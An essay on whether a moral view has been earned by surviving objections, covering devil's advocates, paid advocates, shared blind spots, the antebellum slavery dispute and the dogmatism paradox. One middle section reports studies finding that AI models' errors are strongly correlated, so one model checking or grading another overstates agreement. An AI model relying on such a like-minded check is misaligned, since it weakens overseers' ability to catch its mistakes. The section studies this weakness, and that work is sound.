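Mill thought a person should hear his opponents' arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as well as they can, not only from "his own teachers", who put the arguments in their own words and attach refutations. Otherwise, he will never feel how strong the case against him is. Martin's practice sessions with the retreat leader don't meet this standard, even if the leader states every known objection accurately and answers it correctly.

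Mill described how the Catholic Church handled the problem in his day. Trusted clergy could read heretical books to answer them, but lay people needed special permission, which was hard to get. A layman with doubts would therefore learn about a heresy from a priest who had studied it to refute it. Even if the priest described the heresy honestly, the layman couldn't check his account against the books.

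An *independent challenger* is an objector whose information, incentives and selection the teacher does not control. The challenger need not be neutral, so Martin's friend Paula could own a butcher's shop and still be independent of the retreat leader. An independent challenger can also be a poor objector. For example, a stranger at a bus stop may be independent of the leader but have nothing useful to say about goats.

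### Ways of depending on the teacher

The leader can control Paula's information without telling her what to think. Suppose she is preparing to argue with Martin, and the leader lends her a folder on the case for eating meat. She believes what she says and argues as hard as she can, but the folder leaves out the families who herd goats where no crops will grow, so her case leaves them out too.

Training can limit an objector who has all the information. Owen studied with the leader for ten years, then left, and now eats bacon every morning. He has read everything relevant, including the material about the herders. But he has never questioned the leader's teaching that ethics is only a matter of adding up pleasure and suffering. He will argue with Martin about how much a pig suffers, but it won't occur to him to ask whether anything else matters.

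Incentives can make an objector hold back. If the leader of the retreat decides every spring whether to renew the resident critic's contract, the critic may raise a new objection each Thursday but never press one, perhaps without noticing that he is holding back.

People with doubts may also be afraid to voice them. Nadia, another member of the group, knows the leader's arguments better than any outsider and thinks some of them are bad. But she lives in his house, and all her friends are members. If a tester asks for objections at a meeting, Nadia will keep quiet, and the tester will wrongly count her as someone who has none.

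Nadia could object anonymously, but an experiment reported in *Voice for the Voiceless* suggests that this can go wrong. The experiment put 96 Korean adults into online discussion groups of four, each with three powerful "seniors" and one less powerful "junior". In some discussions, an AI system added its own counter-arguments after every eight messages. In others, the junior could privately send the system an opinion, which it reworded and presented as its own. The system's own counter-arguments made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. When it passed on the juniors' opinions, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. One difficulty was that anonymity denied them recognition for what they had said. Nadia has far more to lose than these juniors did, and she might accept losing the credit if anonymity let her keep her home.

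Finally, the leader can choose the objector. He could invite a real meat-eater who is well informed, unafraid and unpaid, but who quickly loses his temper. As with the selection of arguments, the tester can't detect this choice by examining the challenge itself, because the objector really is doing his best.

### Sincere objectors and assigned ones

A *devil's advocate* argues against a view because someone has assigned them to. Organisations often appoint one to get the benefits of dissent without the bad feeling. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether an assigned objector works as well as a sincere one. It followed up an earlier experiment, and one of the researchers described both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

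In the earlier experiment, four people separated by partitions discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, with options from under $75,000 to over $525,000. The researchers had chosen a case in which everyone would favour a low figure, and all the participants chose less than $150,000. The researchers had also written the messages that each participant seemed to receive from the others. In some groups, everyone appeared to agree. In others, one person appeared to argue for high compensation, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

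Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

In the 2001 experiment, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed objections from a script. Some participants believed the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. The rest knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. Of these, some didn't know the accomplice's real opinion, some knew that the accomplice privately agreed with the majority, and some knew that the accomplice believed the objections. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, which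 did not differ detectably from one another.

The result is strange because participants who knew that the devil's advocate believed the objections heard the same arguments and had the same evidence of sincerity as participants who faced a sincere dissenter. Only the experimenter's request was different. The account in Spirituality & Health suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they cannot persuade that person to abandon an assigned position.

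If that is right, an assigned objector may be worse than none in a survival test. Martin would hear the objections, think of more reasons for his own side and leave better defended, much like the students whom McGuire prepared. But neither experiment measured whether anyone gave up a mistaken opinion, and results from a management problem may not apply to moral convictions. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) gives some support of a different kind. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, groups of three tended to look for information that favoured the option they already preferred. Including someone who really disagreed did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate.

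The original devil's advocate was an official of the Catholic Church. From 1587, he had to find everything that could count against a candidate for sainthood, for example by arguing that the supposed miracles were frauds. Mill admired the practice and remarked that even "the most intolerant of churches" listened patiently to him. But the Church chose, trained and employed the advocate, so he was unlikely to question whether miracles happen at all, even when he disputed a particular one.

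In 1983 the Church streamlined canonisation and gave up the traditional role of devil's advocate. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against her, as Spirituality & Health recounts. Hitchens had already called her a fraud, and the Church had no control over his information, training or livelihood. But the Church chose him and judged what he said. He complained, among other things, that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the Church had rejected a weak objection or failed to recognise a strong one.

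### The case for paid advocates

Courts don't require a defence lawyer to believe her client is innocent. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that paying a different person to argue for each side can be better than paying one neutral person to investigate both. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain and extend this reasoning.

Suppose a school is deciding whether to serve more meat, less meat or the same amount. If someone finds a good reason for one change and nobody finds one for the other, the school will make that change. If it has good reasons for both or for neither, it will keep the menu as it is. A researcher who looks for a reason on one side has a 40 per cent chance of finding one. The school can't tell how hard the researchers have looked, so it can pay them only according to its final decision.

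It could offer one neutral researcher £1,000 if the menu changes in either direction. But once she finds a good reason to serve less meat, she will stop looking, because a reason on the other side would cancel it and lose her the money. Paying her when the menu stays the same is no better, since she could earn the fee by doing nothing.

Now suppose the school hires two advocates and pays each of them £1,000 only if it makes the change he argues for. The advocate for less meat wins if he finds a reason and his opponent doesn't:

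0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Looking is therefore worth £240 more to him than not looking. If the work costs him less than that, he will do it, and so will his opponent. The school then gets a thorough search of both sides, even if neither person cares what people eat.

Beniers and colleagues point out a problem that arises when evidence arrives at different times. If the advocate for eating less meat finds a good reason early, his opponent gives up, because he can at best restore the deadlock, which pays nothing. One solution is to hear the sides in turn and pay the second advocate for whatever he can still achieve, including a deadlock. Martin's objectors face the same problem, because he already has his view when they arrive. A tester who rewards them only for converting him will discourage anyone who could have raised a serious doubt.

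Paying by results is risky because an advocate who earns £1,000 if Martin changes his mind can earn it by frightening or nagging him. Beniers and colleagues also assume that advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence, though real advocates can. The tester would do better to pay for objections that other people judge to be strong, but she would then have to choose the judges.

A sincere opponent may hide evidence too. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the person she advises but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The more they disagree, the more reason she has to gather information, and the less of it she reveals. Paula might work hard to find a study of vegetarian children and then keep quiet about it because the children are healthy. Martin therefore needs someone to check her claims as well as the leader's.

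The case for advocates concerns finding arguments, and the experiments on dissent concern how people react to hearing them. A tester could therefore pay advocates to search for the best objections and then ask people who believe those objections to put them to Martin. Mill said that where no sincere opponent exists, people should imagine one and supply the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise.

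### Ten challengers with the same blind spot

Challengers can all be independent of the teacher without being independent of one another. Suppose Martin's view is unsound, and each of ten challengers has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fatal objection to it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

But suppose all ten grew up in the same city and have never met anyone who depends on a herd. There is a 50 per cent chance that the fatal objection lies in a blind spot they share, in which case none of them will find it. Otherwise, each has a 40 per cent chance. Each challenger still succeeds 20 per cent of the time overall, but the probability that at least one of the ten does is now:

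0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 0.497

| Number of challengers | Someone finds it if they are independent | Someone finds it if they may share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 99% | 49.998% |

No number of challengers from this city can raise the chance of exposing an unsound view to 50 per cent. If a sound view always survives and the ten challengers are independent, a sound view is about 9.3 times as likely as an unsound one to survive them all. With the possible blind spot, it is just under twice as likely. An observer who wrongly thinks the ten are independent will raise her probability that the view is sound from 0.5 to 0.90 instead of 0.67.

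Adding ten more people from the city raises the chance of finding the objection by about a third of a percentage point. Adding one outsider who doesn't share the blind spot raises it to 60 per cent, even if that person is no better than the others and has only a 20 per cent chance of finding the objection.

The tester can't detect shared blind spots by assessing the challengers one at a time, because each has the same 20 per cent success rate with or without them. She has to compare their failures. For example, she could give all ten the same 20 views that other people have already refuted and see which fatal objections each one finds. If the challengers are independent, they should all miss the objection to about two of the views. If they share blind spots as often as in the example, they should all miss it for about ten views.

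### Correlated errors in AI systems

AI systems look like an easy source of challengers. If Martin's teacher was one company's chatbot, a tester could ask several other companies' models to attack his view. Researchers have recently measured how often such models make the same mistakes, mostly on tasks with agreed answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models from different developers make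 more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that trend continues, using better models as challengers will not make the challengers more independent.

One way to express the loss is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If a panel has *n* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the *effective number* of judges is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges equals the panel size, *n*, when the correlation *ρ* is 0, and falls to 1 when the correlation is 1. For any *ρ* above 0, it approaches 1 ÷ *ρ* as the panel grows.

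Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. By the same measure, human judges were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three sets of questions, so they were far from independent too.

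Correlations were higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Using another kind of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of specialised judging systems from two companies.

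Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give figures that are relevant when one AI checks another. The models they tested had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. These figures imply that when one of the three was wrong, a given other model was also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent if their errors had been independent.

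The same researchers tested smaller models that anyone can download and run. These were right only about two thirds of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. A small model would catch roughly 55 per cent of a leading model's mistakes, compared with roughly 40 per cent for a second leading model. The small model would also object to about a third of the leading model's correct answers. Adding five of these small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

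This suggests that a tester who wants to find missed objections should include some weaker but different models and have a person sort out the false alarms. She shouldn't take a vote, because one sound objection can be fatal even if ten of eleven models missed it. Voting is better for other purposes. On that set of questions, a vote among only the three leading models was more accurate than a vote of the mixed panel.

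Shared errors can spoil an AI check of Martin's view in two ways. If several models share the false assumption that crops can grow almost anywhere, none of them will mention the herders. If someone does mention them and Martin replies with what his chatbot told him about irrigation, a second model may mark his reply as correct. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used a model to grade less accurate ones. It gave them too much credit because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

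### Moral judgments and open-ended answers

Questions with agreed answers are an imperfect guide to moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to several models and to a pool of five people, three of whom judged each case. Pairs of leading models agreed 91 per cent of the time on average, and pairs of people 88 per cent. The gap between models and people was larger in the reasons they gave. In cases about everyday wrongdoing, judges could choose from ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping. The number of principles both judges in a pair chose, divided by the number either chose, averaged 0.69 for the leading models, 0.42 for people and 0.35 between people and models.

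Asking several leading models why Martin's view might be wrong may therefore produce a narrower range of reasons than asking a few people, though five people are a small sample of humanity. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models consistently weighted moral concerns such as loyalty differently, although it used few questions and responses. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models closely matched human judgments of real dilemmas when people largely agreed with one another, which is when a tester least needs a challenger.

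Finding objections is also more open-ended than choosing an answer from a list. Some researchers have argued that models form an "Artificial Hivemind" that gives nearly the same response to any creative request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and concluded that it does not establish the claim. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each. Although 81 per cent of the responses compared time to a river, there were also dozens of rarer comparisons, and changing the instructions reliably produced more variety. Nobody had collected human responses for comparison. A tester should therefore ask a model many times, in different ways, and read past the first few objections. This will bring out objections the model seldom mentions, but not those its training has left it unable to recognise.

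### One teacher for a whole society

Suppose one AI system has taught nearly everyone in a country for forty years, and nearly everyone there, including Paula, now thinks it wrong to raise animals for food. The view has hardly any opponents left, though nobody has silenced them. Mill observed that teachers and learners both "go to sleep at their post" once they have no enemy to face. Anyone testing Paula's view there would have to look for challengers the system had not taught.

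The tester could begin with books written before the system existed. The system cannot have influenced the writers, many of whom sincerely held the opposing view and defended it well. But it may determine which old books people find, and may summarise or translate them. The writers also had blind spots, knew nothing about recent developments such as meat grown from cells, and can't correct a reader who misunderstands them. Old books are most useful for objections that don't depend on changing facts, and the tester should read them in full, without the system's help.

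People outside the system's influence can object to its views. A herding community abroad knows what a ban would do to it, and people burdened by a moral view often know things that its supporters have overlooked. But the community may have its own teacher and its own unearned convictions. Its members are also less likely to speak freely if they depend on the country for trade or medicine. And if they learn about the dispute by asking the same AI system, they will soon come under its influence too.

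Diaries, letters and old opinion surveys can show what people in the country thought before the change. The tester can use them mainly to find objections that have disappeared. If people in old letters often worried about herders, and nobody mentions herders now, she can look for the answer that settled the matter. She may find a good one, such as a new crop that grows on dry land. If she finds none, people seem to have dropped the objection without anyone answering it. She needs records made at the time, because someone whose values have changed may misremember what used to worry them. She also needs copies that the system has not been able to edit or select.

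Another AI system could read all of this material faster than she can, but coming from a different company is not enough to make it independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were about as strongly correlated between different companies (0.42) as within one company (0.40). The problem would be worse in this country, because any new model trained on recent writing would learn from people the first system had taught. A more independent model would need training data from before or outside the first system's influence, and developers who did not use that system to grade its answers. Such a model would know little about recent events, so the tester would have to describe them without telling it what to conclude.

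The country could get good objections from all four sources and still change nothing. The philosopher of science Helen Longino proposed four conditions a community must meet for criticism to be effective. It needs recognised places where people can criticise its beliefs. It must take up the criticism, so that its beliefs can change over time in response. It needs public standards that critics can appeal to. And its members must have roughly equal intellectual authority, which allows for differences in knowledge but prevents anyone from winning by power alone.

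A library of old books meets only the first condition. Suppose the country also invites a herder to address its parliament every year. The members listen politely and the clerk records the speech, but it has no effect on the next law on animals. Both his objection and the view he opposes have survived, though nobody has tested one against the other. The Church's hearing of Hitchens leaves a similar doubt about standards, because he and the Church disagreed about whether converting people was a fault.

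Parliament can take up an objection without giving in to it. It might investigate the herder's claim, publish the evidence that his land could support another food, and let him reply. If his reply showed a mistake, Parliament would correct the evidence and, if the mistake was serious enough, change the law. The tester can look for such corrections in the country's past. If critics have raised hundreds of objections over forty years and none has ever led to a change in a law, a textbook or even a footnote, it is more likely that nobody was listening than that the critics were all wrong.

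## The test applied to the dispute over slavery

Almost everybody now agrees that slavery was wrong. Before the Civil War, Americans argued about it for decades, and many slaveholders sincerely believed they were in the right. Because the moral question is now settled, we can ask what a tester in 1840 would have concluded about the people on each side, and whether the test would have misled her.

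### From necessary evil to positive good

Earlier defenders of slavery had often called it a necessary evil, regrettable but too dangerous or expensive to end. In the 1830s some defenders began to say that there was nothing to regret. Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina made the best-known statement of this view in *Slavery a Positive Good*, a speech he gave on 6 February 1837. He argued that in every wealthy and civilised society, one part of the community had lived on the labour of others. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that the labourers must be somebody's property.

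The change from calling slavery a necessary evil to calling it a positive good was itself a moral update, so we can ask whether the people who made it had earned it. Hillsdale College's introduction to the speech notes that the new argument had been almost absent from earlier debates, and that the number of enslaved people had grown from 700,000 in 1790 to more than two million in 1830. The Bill of Rights Institute's introduction describes the new defence as a response to louder abolitionists and to Nat Turner's rebellion, an uprising of enslaved people in Virginia in 1831. None of this was a reason to think better of slavery. The growth in numbers meant that slaveholders had more to lose, and the rebellion suggested that enslaved people were not content.

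Scruples about slavery had given way to self-interest before. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* recounts that most early Protestant colonial projects planned to use free workers. But the Dutch and British then conquered colonies that already relied on slave labour, and found that European labourers kept demanding tolerable conditions.

Calhoun also explained why he would not give any ground. "If we concede an inch, concession would follow concession," he told the Senate, urging it not even to receive abolitionist petitions. Someone who calls slavery a necessary evil has conceded the abolitionists' main point and has to keep explaining why the time to end it hasn't come. Calling it a positive good withdraws that concession. This may have been sensible politics, but it meant resisting sound and unsound objections alike, so a tester can't learn from Calhoun's refusals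 which objections troubled him.

### Burned mail and unread petitions

In the summer of 1835, the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed pamphlets and newspapers to prominent Southerners. On the night of 29 July, a group called the Lynch Men broke into the post office in Charleston, South Carolina, and took the Society's mail. The next night they burned it, along with effigies of leading abolitionists, according to Literary Hub's *Racists Politicized the US Postal System When They Burned Abolitionist Literature*. The historian Richard John, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *The Post Office Has Always Been Political*, put the crowd at 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population.

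Officials then took over the work. According to the Zinn Education Project, Charleston's postmaster, Alfred Huger, arranged for guards to escort incoming mail from the steamboat landing to his office, where anything "incendiary" was quarantined. His superior in Washington, Amos Kendall, admitted that he had no legal authority to keep the pamphlets out, but he would not order Huger to deliver them. The US Postal Service quotes him as explaining that people owe an obligation to the laws "but a higher one to the communities in which ...". Kendall and President Andrew Jackson also urged Congress to ban antislavery mail, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *The Post-Office Controversy*.

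With the mails closed to them, abolitionists turned to petitions. Congress received 130,000 in a single year, according to *Gag Rule*, a United States government page. In May 1836 the House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery without letting it be "debated, printed, read or referred", as quoted by DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site. From 1840 the House refused even to accept them. The Senate never adopted a similar formal rule, despite Calhoun's efforts.

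John Quincy Adams, a former president who represented Massachusetts in the House, spent eight years trying to get around the gag rule. He once presented a petition, supposedly from a group of Georgians, that demanded his own removal as chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. Historians doubt that any Georgian wrote it, but it drew his opponents into the long argument about slavery that their rule existed to prevent. Some of them wanted to censure him, but the House shelved the motion 106 to 93, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

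Enslaved people, who knew the most about slavery, had the least chance to describe it. Southern courts did not let them testify against whites, so if a planter beat a man in front of twenty enslaved witnesses, none of them could say so under oath. Asking them informally was little better, because an enslaved man who was asked by a visitor whether he was content had to answer knowing that his owner would hear of it.

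Suppose Edmund, a planter near Charleston in 1840, has answered every objection he has heard. When a visitor from Boston quotes the golden rule, Edmund says he treats his slaves as he would want a master to treat him if he were a slave. The visitor objects to whipping, and Edmund points out that Boston schoolmasters whip children. The visitor complains that slaves can't vote or control their own property, and Edmund asks whether the visitor's wife can. Real defenders of slavery gave replies like these.

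Edmund has shown that he can argue, and he has caught his visitor in an inconsistency about women. The visitor could resolve that inconsistency by demanding more for his wife, so it doesn't support slavery. Edmund has shown very little about how he came to his view. He has heard a biased sample of objections, which nearly any white man in Charleston, thoughtful or not, could have withstood. A mob, a postmaster, a legislature and the courts each kept some objections from reaching him. No single teacher arranged this, and Edmund need not have approved of any of it.

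One objection reached Edmund anyway. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher describes the "endless volumes" in which slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. They said owners treated slaves better and didn't cast them out when the price of cotton fell. Anderson replies that enslaved people were continually escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking for masters. Edmund knows about the escapes because two of his own men have run away, but he blames a harsh overseer and meddling abolitionists. Censorship can't explain why he keeps his view despite this objection, since he has the evidence and gives it no weight.

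### Anderson on the bias of the powerful

Anderson thinks that mistakes like Edmund's are predictable. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people find it very hard to distinguish what they want from what is right when they can enforce their demands on others. Most people meet objections, but a slaveholder can ignore or punish them, so nothing corrects him. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, explains that on Anderson's account such people distort the facts or the principles until their obligations become less demanding or no longer apply to them. Their errors therefore tend to favor them, and thinking harder may only give them better excuses.

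Good intentions are not enough to prevent this. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet opposed slavery and wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but his plan for abolition would have kept most enslaved people in slavery for decades. He imagined that they would form mobs and take revenge if freed at once, and that their former masters, whose cruelty he acknowledged, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. Condorcet may have had other reasons for treating the two cases differently, but he had not asked enslaved people about his plan.

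Anderson's remedy is *contention*, which includes petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and other ways of refusing to comply with a rule. Contention makes powerful people listen by disrupting their lives, and it also informs them. Every escape gave slaveholders evidence that someone did not accept being enslaved. Anderson compares contention to the double-blind trials that protect medical researchers from wishful thinking, because it makes a moral conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true.

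A boycott is also a form of pressure, which can make people give up sound views as well as unsound ones. Anderson can answer that refusal is moral evidence, because she thinks moral principles are those that people can "will together". Someone who rejects that theory will give refusal less weight, since thieves refuse to accept property law without showing that it is wrong. But even he should admit that an enslaved person's escape counts against the claim that enslaved people were content. If a sugar merchant turns against slavery during a boycott, a tester still has to find out whether he did so because he understood the objection or only because he lost money.

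Anderson's main evidence comes from Britain, where an organised campaign against the slave trade began in 1787. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. She opens one lecture with John Newton, the author of the hymn "Amazing Grace", who had captained slave ships. In the University of Bath's retelling, *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists seriously challenged it. Newton himself wrote that custom, example and self-interest "had blinded my eyes" (quoted in the Cowper and Newton Museum's *Two Curates, Two Baptists, and a Poet*). His explanation is close to Anderson's, but Tam points out that some historians think Newton changed his mind before the campaign began and only spoke up during it.

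Emancipation also tested its opponents' prediction that freed people would work only enough to survive, which would ruin the economy. Fuerstein, in *Democratic Experiments*, reports Anderson's finding that ordinary economic incentives were enough to motivate them to work beyond subsistence. The prediction had rested largely on a belief that Black people were naturally lazy, so its failure counted against that belief too.

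Many white observers still thought they had been right. Freed people often refused to work long hours on plantations and grew food for their own families instead. Whites who admired independence in themselves called this laziness. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, therefore argues that the people affected should help interpret such experiments as well as design them.

### How much the arguments did

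Tam doubts that the British campaign fits Anderson's account. Most of the campaign's founders, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, wrote influential books and helped form the Sons of Africa, but Black abolitionists remained a small minority. Rebellions by enslaved people in the colonies won over some future activists. But enslaved people had rebelled throughout history, so Tam thinks rebellion alone cannot explain the breakthrough between 1787 and 1807.

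Arguments may have mattered more than Anderson allows. Cambridge Papers' *The Abolition of the Slave Trade* describes a flood of sermons, pamphlets, treatises and poems, and calls the petitioning before the 1833 act the greatest such campaign in British history. People who signed had usually heard a case for signing, though a signature doesn't show whether the case or the minister who made it persuaded them. In Parliament, according to Tam, defenders of the trade avoided questions of justice and argued that Britain needed the money. They seem to have expected to lose the moral argument.

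Calhoun also feared persuasion. He warned that the current generation of Northerners would soon be replaced by one "taught to hate" the South. Southerners who burned pamphlets may have had a similar fear, since people seldom destroy arguments they expect to fail. But they also called the mail "insurrectionary", so they may have worried less that it would convert their neighbours than that it would incite another slave revolt like Nat Turner's.

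Tam draws a different lesson from the debates in Parliament. She argues that most Britons already knew slavery was evil but went along with the trade because their society did, until abolitionists persuaded them that it dishonoured Britain. If she is right, much of the change after 1787 was in what people would do about a view they already held, and testing whether that view survived counter-argument would not have detected this change.

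The timing of the abolition campaign is also hard to explain by the quality of the arguments. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign's start to conditions created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. HistPhil (2023) adds that a conservative backlash against the French Revolution then halted the campaign's progress for a time, although that revolution gave no good reason to think better of the slave trade.

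The two readings conflict less than they first appear to, because contention by enslaved people supplied some of the best premises for argument. The argument that people don't run away from happiness had force only because enslaved people did run away, and abolitionists had to tell people in Manchester or Boston about it. Contention by those affected also can't be the only route to moral progress. Pigs and small children can't petition or organise strikes, so others must have argued for the legal protection, however partial, that both have gained.

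### Testing the abolitionists

The abolitionists' view went through a much harder test than Edmund's. The slaveholders who challenged it were independent of the abolitionists, believed what they said, and had a fortune at stake in finding a good objection. Some of their objections included predictions that could have turned out to be right, such as the one about freed people's work.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people who came to oppose slavery for good reasons still opposed it after ten years of hostile argument, and that 15 per cent of those who had only followed a popular minister did too. A view's survival then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability that the view was earned from 0.5 to 0.8. In Charleston, where few objections got through, nearly everyone's view would have survived, earned or not, so survival there would be much weaker evidence that a view was earned.

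These figures are invented, and the real ratio for abolitionists may have been lower. Abolitionists faced mobs as well as arguments, and a person can hold out against a mob from stubbornness. Historians also know more about the abolitionists who persisted than about those who quietly gave up.

How abolitionists responded to a good objection is more revealing than the fact that they kept their position. *The Problem of Moral Progress* describes three moderate Protestants, William Ellery Channing, Francis Wayland and Horace Bushnell, who opposed slavery but could not show from the letter of the Bible that it was a sin in itself. They conceded the point and argued that slavery had been acceptable in biblical times but had since become a sin. Although a suspicious tester might say that they had kept their conclusion and looked for a new way to support it, they had to accept the deeply unorthodox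 idea that morality itself makes progress, whereas Calhoun gave up only an embarrassing admission when he changed his argument.

Even hostile challengers left part of the abolitionists' view untested. In 1807, the year Parliament abolished the slave trade, William Wilberforce, the trade's leading opponent in Parliament, wrote that enslaved people were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom, as the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* recounts. Slaveholders could attack his belief that slavery was wrong, but they shared his mistake about enslaved people's readiness for freedom, so they would not challenge him on how soon slavery should end.

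Black abolitionists did object. Tam, summarising Anderson, says that white abolitionists tended to ask for pity and protection, while Black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. Enslaved people who freed themselves or fought as soldiers also gave others evidence that they were fit for freedom. People who suffer a harm have a reason to notice a fault that both sides of the official debate are comfortable with, though they won't always agree about the remedy and can be mistaken about it. A tester who had invited only slaveholders to challenge Wilberforce would have missed that fault.

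### Judging the case with hindsight

According to the Constructive Dialogue Institute, the legal scholar Robert George sometimes asks his students what they would have thought about slavery had they been white Southerners before abolition. They all say they would have been abolitionists, which George calls nonsense. A tester looking back at the dispute may flatter herself in the same way. She already knows which objections were fatal, so Edmund's replies seem evasive to her and Channing's change of ground seems an honest correction. In 1840 she would have had to judge the objections herself, probably with help from people who had grown up with the same assumptions.

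Choosing a case because it ended well also makes contention look more reliable than it is. According to the University of Bath's account of Anderson's lecture, social movements can be reactionary and can fail. White Southerners also engaged in contention when they seceded in 1861 rather than accept a president who opposed the spread of slavery. Anderson could reply that they were defending their power over others, but a tester can use that answer only if she already knows who has power over whom. Abolition may not have been inevitable either, a question Brown discussed with 80,000 Hours. If it had failed, Edmund's descendants might now argue that their view had survived for two more centuries.

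Some of the evidence against Edmund's test did not depend on knowing how the dispute would end. A traveller with no opinion about slavery could have watched the bonfire of pamphlets in Charleston and asked whose testimony the courts refused to hear. She would then have had good reason to give little weight to the fact that the defence of slavery had survived, though she could not have concluded that slavery was wrong, because people burn false pamphlets as well as true ones. Adams won over Northern congressmen with a similar argument. According to the National Archives, he told them that stifling the right to petition was wrong whatever they thought about slavery. The House repealed the gag rule in 1844.

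## When a well-founded moral view fails the test

The earlier calculation assumed that one earned view in five would collapse under challenge. Grace's could be one of them. At 24 she took a job in a home for adults with severe intellectual disabilities, thinking that most of the residents would have been better off dying as babies. Eleven years later, she feeds and washes Tom, a resident who can't speak, every morning, and she thinks his life matters as much as anyone's. She also thinks it would be wrong for a hospital to put him at the back of the queue because of his disability.

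Simon, a champion debater, tells her that hospitals can't treat everyone, so they should spend their money where it does the most good. He says a year of life does more good if the person is healthier, and cites surveys by health economists in which the public rated a year with a disability like Tom's as worth about half a year in good health. He concludes that hospitals should treat most other patients before Tom.

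Grace thinks about this for a week and can't find a mistake in any step. A strict tester would count it against her if she gave up her view, because the view didn't persist, or if she kept it, because she didn't answer the objection, but either choice could be reasonable.

### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a line of reasoning that would let Grace ignore Simon. If she knows that her view is true, she knows that any evidence against it must be misleading. She should disregard evidence that she knows is misleading. So once she knows she is right, she can disregard every future objection. Each step seems plausible, but hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. Kripke presented this *dogmatism paradox* in a lecture in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, and Gilbert Harman published it the following year.

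Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose you know that your car is in the car park, and then Doug, a reliable colleague, says he saw a car just like it being towed. Before he spoke, you could have said that any such report would be misleading. But you no longer know where your car is, so you no longer know that his report is misleading, even if the car hasn't moved.

Most philosophers who study knowledge accepted this reply. It means a person can reasonably give up a true and well-founded view. If Simon's argument is like Doug's report, Grace should become less sure about Tom, even though she was right and had good reasons.

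Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist could still keep her knowledge by making sure she never meets Doug. Some evidence is also too weak to destroy knowledge, but ignoring it still seems dogmatic. For example, if you know that a coin is fair, a short run of heads won't change that. In such cases, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues, Harman's defenders must tell people to lower their confidence because of evidence they know is misleading, which she thinks sounds bizarre.

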